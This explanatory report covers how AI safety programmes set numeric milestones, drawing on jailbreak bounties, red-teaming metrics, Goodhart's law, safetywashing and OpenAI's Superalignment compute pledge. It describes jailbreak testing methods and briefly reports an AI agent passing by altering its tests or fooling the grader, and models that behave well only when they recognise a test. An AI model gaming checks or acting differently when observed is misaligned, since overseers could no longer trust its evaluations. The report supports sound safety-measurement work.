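# Numeric milestones in AI safety programmes: how to set them and what they do to timing and effort

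## What numeric milestones are and where AI safety programmes use them

A numeric milestone is a specified quantity, test result or share of work that an organisation aims to reach by a set date. British ministers have used targets for decades in areas from the health service to carbon emissions, according to *Using targets*, a guide for ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. AI companies now set dated targets for safety work, the research, testing and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

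Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a numeric milestone on 19 February 2026. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report, and Anthropic's had hundreds of participants. The goal covered only the company's classifier guards against chemical and biological weapons. These guards are filters that screen what users send to a model and what the model returns. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success because it saw a technical path but regarded the task as a research problem. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its finished or changed goals, gives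 the full wording.

Searching for jailbreaks is a form of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming more broadly as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Red-teaming is one kind of evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Some milestones concern evaluation throughput, the number of evaluations a team completes to a stated standard in a given time.

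Anthropic hoped that the method would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers with large teams, so parity with the bounty hunters was an interim target, a milestone on the way to a larger goal. The end goal, the final state that interim targets should lead to, was a set of safeguards that hold against such attackers. A team can reach an interim target on time and still be years from the end goal.

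The February wording set a date and a comparison but no number of jailbreaks. Anthropic would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty, and would decide later what counted as "substantial". Many safety milestones similarly set a firm date for a result that someone must still interpret.

### Four jobs for a milestone

Organisations use milestones to set internal priorities, pay out funding, decide whether a model can be released, and let outsiders check whether a promise has been kept.

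The red-teaming goal belonged to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals in security, safeguards, policy and alignment (work to ensure that models do not cause harm of their own accord). Anthropic (2026) explains in the roadmap's introduction that many of the goals require people in different departments, with different managers, to work together. It mainly hopes that making the goals public will serve as a "forcing function", a commitment that makes an organisation prioritise work it would otherwise postpone. It also wants to encourage rival developers to publish their own goals, and to show policymakers and customers where safety practice is heading.

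Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explains more openly why such work needs pressure: it can require sacrifices from several departments and sometimes conflicts with the company's short-term competitive and commercial needs. Anthropic therefore commits to avoid weakening a goal merely because it has failed to achieve it, though it may change goals for other reasons. It also does not think all safety work needs a date. In May 2026, it declined to set a new goal on data retention because it expected other internal processes to supply enough pressure.

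The evidence that the forcing works is Anthropic's own account. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says earlier versions pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what the company would have built without the policy. The earlier versions were also stronger, since Anthropic meant them to make safeguards a requirement for launching new models. The roadmap's goals are public but non-binding, so success under the earlier versions is only partial evidence that the roadmap will work.

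The older kind of requirement is a gate, a milestone that an organisation must meet before something else may happen. Anthropic's original policy, of September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated capability level. The company has since loosened this arrangement, but its policy still contains a numeric trigger. If Anthropic judges that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, it takes on further safety duties, including internal red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty. The date 1 January 2027 is not entirely arbitrary, because Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027 and expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then.

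The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur in a month, for example at 1 percent, as judged by third-party assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper on the pacing of AI development, examines whether a company could keep within such a limit.

Payment can also depend on a result. A funder may hold back the next instalment of a grant until the grantee has shown a stated result. Bug bounties pay for results on a small scale. C# Corner, a website for software developers, reposted the announcement of a programme that offered up to $25,000 for each verified "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that consistently defeats a model's protections across a wide range of topics. This kind of bounty sets a price per finding but no target total, and it does not show what effect a deadline has.

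Numeric milestones also let outsiders check a promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, welcome the roadmap because concrete near-term goals make it easier to assess how realistic the company's plans are and how much progress it has made. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. With the red-teaming goal, for example, any reader could check whether the January 2027 date had passed, but Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result.

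These jobs conflict. A goal meant to stretch a team has to carry some risk of failure, and Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as ambitious yet achievable. But once money or a product launch depends on the same goal, the people who set it have a reason to make it easy, and the people who grade it have a reason to be lenient. For example, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because, it argued, the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a capability threshold had been reached, since doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

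Experience in government suggests another limit. The Institute for Government holds that targets can signal priorities and strengthen accountability, but that staff may pursue "easy wins" instead of deeper improvements. It considers targets powerful for raising minimum standards but ineffective for driving excellence. Anthropic's goal, "World-class internal red-teaming", was one of excellence, so the Institute's view suggests that a target was poorly suited to it. The comparison is loose, since public-service targets usually apply to many hospitals or schools at once and Anthropic's applied to one company. Still, a target of giving every model a basic set of tests before launch would be closer to what targets have done well elsewhere.

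### Why safety work is hard to count

Safety work mostly produces knowledge, or justified confidence that a system will not do harm, and neither can be measured in units. By contrast, workers at a plant that destroys chemical weapons can weigh what they have destroyed, and the destruction is permanent.

A count of completed studies can rise without settling the question the studies were meant to answer, as Anthropic's work on biological risk shows. Its models came to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous.

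The items in a tally also differ greatly in size and difficulty, so two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same harm may have almost nothing in common. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found that engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words.

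The researchers then measured the effect of the instructions alone. They took five real sets of instructions from companies and research bodies and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker, attack method and judge stayed the same. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very exactly yielded more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success, and explicit definitions of harm with lower success. Because the attackers were AI systems, the result may not carry over in the same form to human testers. Still, it means that a team with a quota of successful attacks could move closer to it by rewriting its instructions, without any change in the model's safety.

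AI models also keep changing while they are being tested. Anthropic found that its biological studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Attackers change too, and the company promises to maintain the rigour of its current protections but not any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Unlike the destruction of a weapon, a safety result can therefore go out of date, and a milestone met one year may need to be met again the next.

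A test that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because either the system is safe or the test is weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts red-teaming as empirically effective, but lists among its drawbacks that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. In 2026, Anthropic ran a new oversight check on a sample of its training data. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run again flagged nothing. The existing reviews may have caught everything important, or the new check may have missed the same problems they did, and the results fit either explanation.

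Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much an empty result should count. Suppose that a model produces harmful output either at some rate *p* or at half that rate, and that a tester sends it *n* prompts and sees no harm. The odds that the model is the worse of the two are then multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

The closer this factor is to 1, the less the tester has learned. The table applies Kaur's formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, for someone who starts by thinking the two possibilities are equally likely.

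| Harm rate of the worse model | Factor after a clean test | Remaining chance that the model is the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% |

A clean test is strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones, which include some of the catastrophic failures that safety programmes most want to exclude. A progress report would show the same entry, "520 prompts, no failures", for every row.

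The same reasoning separates a strong test from a weak one. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would succeed nine times in ten against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. The success rates are illustrative, and Kaur works for the research arm of a security vendor, but anyone can check the algebra. It assumes that each prompt is a roughly independent trial. A model that recognises a test and behaves well throughout breaks that assumption, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence of safety.

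### Two open questions

Anyone who sets a numeric milestone for safety work assumes that the target will change when and how hard people work, and that progress on the count reflects progress in safety. Either assumption can be true without the other. A team may hurry to complete tests that teach it little, or do valuable work at the same pace it would have kept without the target.

Even a careful count may not reflect safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could use that content to do harm. They also rarely compare the model's help with what a motivated person could find through an ordinary web search. The amount of effort needed is uncertain too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the value of extra time for safety depends on how productively safety research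 turns that time into protection, a figure nobody knows. A short delay adds a lot of safety if research is productive, but the same limit on risk can require years if it is weak.

There is no known controlled study of how milestones affect timing and effort inside an AI safety programme. Such a study would have to compare similar teams with and without a dated target, but there are few frontier companies, and they differ in many ways besides their targets. The closest experiment, by Feffer and colleagues, held time and query limits fixed and did not test incentives because its attackers were AI systems. The other evidence from AI is a few company statements, most of them from 2026 and graded by the companies that made them. Drug review, patent examination, energy research and the destruction of chemical weapons have much longer records of work under targets and deadlines, although what those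 programmes counted was usually easier to define than safety.

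## Choosing what to count: resources, work done or safety gained

A safety programme can count the resources it spends (inputs), the work it produces (outputs), or the change in safety that the work was meant to bring about (outcomes).

| | Input | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Share of computing power given to safety research | Evaluations completed | Fall in the success rate of a fixed set of attackers |
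| What the team must do | Spend more | Finish more | Make the system harder to break |
| How the team can cheat | Relabel existing work as safety work, or count old and idle chips | Pick short, easy items | Weaken the attackers, or pick a test the system already passes |
| Earliest useful reading | On the day managers allocate the resource | Within weeks | After the work ends and, for rare disasters, perhaps never |

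The measures available to managers earliest are also the least direct measures of safety. Output counts fall in between, and they can be hard to interpret even when they are accurate. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, added that AI-driven searches were typically uncovering issues on this scale across the industry. The count therefore partly reflects a powerful new search tool, and it does not show how many of the issues an intruder could have used.

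### How a reward for one task affects another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. The worker puts effort *t*₁ into the measured task and *t*₂ into the unmeasured task, and *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) measures the time and fatigue this takes. The employer sees a noisy reading of *t*₁ and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of that reading.

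The worker adds effort to the measured task until the burden of one more unit equals α, the pay for that unit. The unmeasured task earns nothing extra, so the worker stops as soon as more effort becomes a burden. This can still leave effort well above zero, because people do some work willingly. If the employer raises α, the worker does more of the measured task. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, the unmeasured task then becomes a burden sooner, and the worker does less of it.

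The employer's best choice of α is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ² · (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

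The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the employer loses for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is the gain from more measured work minus the loss from less unmeasured work. If the loss cancels the gain, the best reward is zero, even when the measurement is perfect. The denominator shrinks the reward further when the measurement is noisy.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a safety team has 40 hours a week, and each evaluation takes two hours to run to the minimum standard. The team spends its remaining hours investigating more deeply, by following up odd results and trying other ways to make the model fail. Without a numeric target, it completes five evaluations a week and has 30 hours left for this deeper work.

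Suppose managers now reward each completed evaluation with *R* points of credit. The team dislikes departing from its usual mix, so we subtract ½(*N* − 5)² points when it completes *N* evaluations. Its net points are highest when it completes 5 + *R* evaluations. Suppose also that the safety value of the week is the number of evaluations multiplied by the hours of depth, so neither has value without the other.

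| Reward per evaluation | Evaluations completed | Hours of depth | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| 15 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A modest reward helps this team because it was running too few evaluations. At a reward of 10, the team completes three times as many as it did at first, but the safety value has fallen back to its starting level. At 15, the count is higher still, but the work has no safety value. A manager who saw only the count would think every increase in the reward had worked. If the team had already been completing ten evaluations a week, any reward would have done harm.

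A weak reward, or none, is better when the uncounted work matters more than the counted work, when both compete for the same hours, or when the team already does about enough of what the manager can count. A strong reward is safer when the counted work makes the uncounted work easier, for example when a team builds testing software that also speeds up its investigations. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs. One group could run a standard set of tests under a quota while another investigates without one.

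Praise, promotion and public credit can have the same effect as financial rewards. In an example from the Institute for Government, former care minister Norman Lamb recalled that targets for physical health dominated discussion in the British health department, and that officials gave mental health no real thought or time. This is one minister's recollection, but it matches the pattern the model predicts.

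### Goodhart's law

The multitask model explains how a target can harm work that nobody counts. A target can also make the count itself less reliable. This problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who described it in monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It covers several faults, and each needs its own remedy.

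One fault of counting completed work is that a team that must finish fifty evaluations by December has a reason to choose quick ones, even if it reports its work honestly. Anthropic's quick biology tests and its long laboratory trial would each add one to such a count, although the trial took far more work. An organisation can prevent much of this by fixing the list of items, or the mix of large and small ones, before the work starts.

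A measure can also stop correlating with the goal once it becomes a target. Suppose that models which resist a public list of jailbreaks usually resist other attacks too. The list is then a fair test, as long as nobody trains a model on it. But a team with a target for the list will be tempted to train against those prompts, and may end up with a model that blocks them and little else. The remedy is to grade the model on attacks the team has not seen.

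The third fault is manipulation, in which someone changes the reading without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, a team can lower its attackers' success rate by giving them less time. AI systems can also manipulate a measure. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* gives the example of an AI agent that must make a program pass its tests and does so by altering the tests or fooling the grader. To guard against manipulation, the organisation needs a grader with no stake in the result and a record of the test that neither the team nor the model can edit.

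### Safety scores that rise with general capability

A safety score can improve even if nobody does any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in widely used safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It defines safetywashing as presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which the models differ most, to turn these results into one capability score per model. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical,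 and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
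| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to attacks written by people | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so several of the safety benchmarks were at least as closely correlated with general capability as a typical capability test is. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the capability score with the amount of computing used to train each model.

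A company could promise a higher TruthfulQA score by next year and keep the promise by training a larger model that it was going to train anyway. On the biosecurity benchmark, the same company would have to work hard just to keep its score from falling as its models improved. A target of a ten-point improvement could therefore require no safety work on TruthfulQA and a great deal on the biosecurity benchmark.

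A property can be important even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. Truthful answers, for example, are worth having even if models become more truthful simply by getting larger. But Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers would do better to work on problems that will remain as models grow. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that the benchmark is good.

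The study's researchers partly accept that testing a safety method on a single model, before and after applying it, avoids the problem by keeping capability roughly constant. The Brier score, for example, combines accuracy with calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It can help to compare calibration methods on one model, but across different models its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent. The researchers doubt that people will respect such limits on how a metric should be used. They point out that Google DeepMind reported results on one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety metric, although the benchmark's designers had included that part only as a comparison. An organisation that sets its own milestone is in a better position, because it can specify in the goal that all tests use the same model.

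With only 26 models, a correlation of about 30 percent in either direction could easily be due to chance. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models for safety. The researchers recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

Resource pledges seem to avoid these difficulties, since chips and staff are easier to count than safety. The best-documented case is from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 5 July 2023, the company announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem within four years and dedicated to it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute means processing power, mainly from specialised chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and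 Jan Leike, who had led its alignment team, would run Superalignment.

OpenAI gave a precise percentage but did not say how to calculate it. A source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, *Fortune*) that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The base of the percentage mattered too. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's total as it bought more chips. If capacity doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would be a fortieth of the total three years later.

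It was also unclear whose work would count. A later passage of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* assigned the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have counted work outside the Superalignment team. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), so a count of new safety staff would have had to exclude them.

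About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. The team drew on OpenAI's normal compute budget, which was reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

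In April 2026, an investigation by *The New Yorker* gave a more exact estimate, which thezvi quotes at length in the commentary *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

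The 1 to 2 percent figure matches the loosest reading that Kahn's source offered. OpenAI could have argued in early 2024 that it was on schedule and would supply the rest by 2027. But *The New Yorker* also reports that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. If so, OpenAI was not planning a large increase near the deadline.

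Most of the sources were anonymous, and the two investigations may have relied on some of the same people. But Leike complained on the record, and the accounts agree that the team got far less compute than OpenAI had pledged. He also told *The New Yorker* that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so it helped OpenAI even though the company didn't keep it.

Input targets may still be useful despite this case. Compute limited this research, and OpenAI already set its compute budget every quarter. If it had published a quarterly target in chip-hours, with a minimum standard for the chips, people could have noticed a shortfall within months.

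### Compute and staff pledges in 2026

OpenAI announced further changes on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company had learned that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

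One figure from that announcement resembles the old pledge but measures something different. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. According to Xataka, that percentage is relative to the computing used for the model activity that OpenAI monitors, and it varies with the workload. It is not a share of the company's total chips, budget or researchers. If a quarter of a company's computing were monitored this way, the monitoring would use slightly less than 5 percent of the new total.

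Whether to count monitoring as safety compute depends on the purpose of the target. Monitoring may prevent harm, so it belongs in a total of the compute the company uses for protection. But it is also part of running dangerous models, and it rises whenever the company runs more of them. Counting it towards a target for safety research would let the company report progress simply because it was using riskier systems.

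Compute that a company removes from a risky model does not necessarily go to safety. OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments after 7 August. In the following week, the allocation of chips to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Other classes of model received about 85 percent of the freed chips. Some of the work done with those chips may have concerned safety, but the figures do not show how much.

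Broad categories make such claims even harder to judge. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported that ten current and former employees had described a shift of resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. Both statements could be true if much of that research concerned the models behind ChatGPT. An outsider would need the company's list of projects to find out.

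Anthropic measured its pledge by the number of people it moved. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also reports. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The earlier group came mainly from teams that train and run its models.

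Moving staff from those teams is a stronger signal than renaming a safety team, because the company gives up other work. But outsiders can verify only part of the move. They can see whether a new model appears, and may notice some job title changes on public profiles. To judge the size of the shift, they would also need to know how many technical staff the company has, how much time the transferred employees spend on safety, when they return, and whether Anthropic hires replacements for their old teams.

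Some of the work that Anthropic includes also serves a commercial purpose. Its secure computing clusters protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from thieves who might misuse them, but they also protect the company's technical secrets from competitors. A security target can reasonably count the full cost of these clusters, but a target for alignment research should not.

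Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes that outsiders checking a compute pledge can in principle detect and measure computing, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. An auditor could therefore confirm how many chips a company used and still disagree about what they were for.

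Gan's theoretical model also shows why a pledge needs a timetable. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk, so when safety compute is taken from customers, it is generally better in the model to give safety a larger share early on. A company that supplies most of the promised compute in the final year may meet its total but lose much of the benefit. How much it loses again depends on how productive safety research is.

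### A procedure for choosing a measure

1. Write down the change in safety that you want, and what you would expect to see if the work failed. The Institute for Government also advises asking whether something other than a target would serve the purpose better.
2. Use an outcome measure if you can get a reliable reading before you have to act on it. Otherwise count outputs, and check a sample of them for quality. Use an input measure when a shortage of staff or compute is what holds the work back.
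3. List the important work that the measure leaves out. If it competes for the same people's time, keep the reward small, give the work to a separate group, or set no target.
4. Check whether the score would improve with a more capable model and no extra safety work. If it would, compare results on the same model before and after the safety work.
5. Ask someone outside the team to find ways to reach the number without improving safety, and change the rules to prevent them.
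6. For a resource pledge, state the amount, the base of any percentage, the amount due in each period and the kinds of work that count. Name an outsider who may inspect the records.
7. Set a date to review the measure, and drop it if the team has started to neglect more important work.

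## Setting a milestone for red-teaming

A red team produces a list of ways to make a system fail. The length of the list depends on how weak the system is and on the testers' skill, effort, hours and access, so a rise or fall in the number of findings can come from a change in the testing rather than in the system.

Outsiders have attacked Anthropic's safeguards in several organised tests. The figures below come from SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025); *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which helped run one of the tests; SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*; and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

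| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty with ten forbidden questions, reported February 2025 | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | Nobody got answers to more than five questions |
| Public challenge with eight levels, 3–10 February 2025 | 339 people, more than 300,000 chat interactions | Four teams passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Public bounty on the Fable 5 model, reported June 2026 | About 1,000 hours, about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a specific task |
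| Bounty on biological classifiers with eight questions, reported November 2026 | 430 hours over seven weeks | A severe jailbreak for one question, weaker ones for three |
| Cybersecurity test of two newer models by two expert teams, reported November 2026 | More than 225 hours, more than 42,000 requests | No universal jailbreak |

### Hours, testers and attempts

Hours of testing are easy to record, and companies have reported them for years. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. A clean result after 1,000 hours is better evidence than a clean result after ten. But a team can fill its hours with repetitive work, and a test that lasts weeks may involve little effort. The 430 hours on the biological classifiers came to about 61 hours a week for the whole bounty, roughly what one and a half full-time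 employees would work. Hours are most useful as a minimum that a team must spend searching before it may report that a system withstood the attacks.

The number of testers is a rough guide to how many different ideas went into the search, but it misleads because testers' skill is so uneven. In the public challenge of February 2025, four teams won all $55,000 of the prize money. A programme could double its number of testers by recruiting beginners and learn little more, or lose half of them without affecting the results if the best ones stayed. A milestone can avoid this problem by counting only testers with a stated qualification, such as having broken a comparable system before.

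The number of attempts used to be a fair measure of labour, but software can now make many attempts with little human effort. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes one operator whose AI agent ran 674 attacks on one of Meta's models in about three hours. The human testers in the Fable 5 bounty averaged about 100 attempts an hour. In another Anthropic test, experts tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. They sent about 102,200 requests in the roughly 27 hours before their first substantial success, or nearly 3,800 an hour. A target of 100,000 attempts could therefore take 1,000 hours of work or little more than one day. A fall in the number of attempts may even be a good sign if testers have stopped sending thousands of near-copies and started thinking about each attempt.

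### Valid findings and distinct kinds of failure

A valid finding is one that a grader has checked against a written definition. The definition can change the count more than the testing does. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported that they had defeated the safeguards in 11. According to 智东西, Anthropic checked the records and rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had also used another model with weaker safeguards or none. Anthropic's definition required the protected model to carry out every step by itself. That rule is sensible for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker can use two models, so the nine rejected cases still matter for estimating how much harm is possible.

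People also argue about definitions after the fact. SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model. A milestone that defines success beforehand gives both sides less to argue about.

Even with a fixed definition, a better red team finds more flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on ordinary software, in which Anthropic asked nine AI models to use source code to find 21 known bugs in old versions of four programs. Each model had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 submissions per run, and the researchers counted each bug once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The software was the same every time, so the whole increase came from the models doing the searching.

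A red team can borrow this design by keeping a frozen copy of an old system and attacking it again each year. If the team finds more flaws in the frozen copy than it did last year, it has improved, and managers can allow for that when they read the results for the current system. The testers should not already know the flaws. In the software experiment, Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs published through 2024 without seeing any code.

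The number of distinct kinds of failure is harder to inflate than the number of findings, because a hundred reports of one weakness add only one kind. A rise usually means that the testers searched more widely or that the system has more separate weaknesses. But a grader who treats every new wording as a new kind can still count dozens from one flaw, so the team should define its categories, and a rule for adding to them, before testing starts.

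Neither count measures severity. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's early classifier work, told SecurityInfoWatch that some jailbreaks only get a model to swear, while others turn its safety mechanisms off completely. Anthropic notes in a proposal for rating jailbreaks that the industry has no agreed severity scale. A milestone therefore has to include its own severity scale.

### Success rate per attempt

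A success rate is successes divided by attempts, so it does not rise just because a team works longer. If the attacks stay the same, a lower rate means stronger safeguards. Anthropic ran an automated test of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back when the model blocked it. SC World reported that the attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. It had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. A team could therefore lower its overall rate by adding hard tasks, without changing the model.

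A better attacker also raises the success rate. Anthropic gave an old and a new automated red-teaming system similar budgets on the same 124 cybersecurity tasks. The old system succeeded on 75 (60 percent) and the new one on 118 (95 percent).

A success rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts at each of ten harmful requests and succeeds once on each. Its success rate is 0.1 percent per attempt but 100 percent per request, and someone who wants the harmful answer needs only one success. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get through at least once. It tested 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm, and three AI judges rechecked every apparent success by majority vote. A rate per request is usually the better basis for a safety milestone, provided there is a fixed limit on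 attempts.

Both rates can miss failures that develop over a long conversation. Anthropic warned in a research paper of 13 November 2026 that a model's refusals of isolated prompts can be a poor guide to its behaviour in actual use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### Expert time to a working jailbreak

A safety team wants to know how much effort an attack takes, and the time an expert needs to find a working jailbreak is a close measure of this. A longer time suggests stronger safeguards, but a shorter time may mean either that the safeguards have weakened or that the experts have better tools, more practice or more information.

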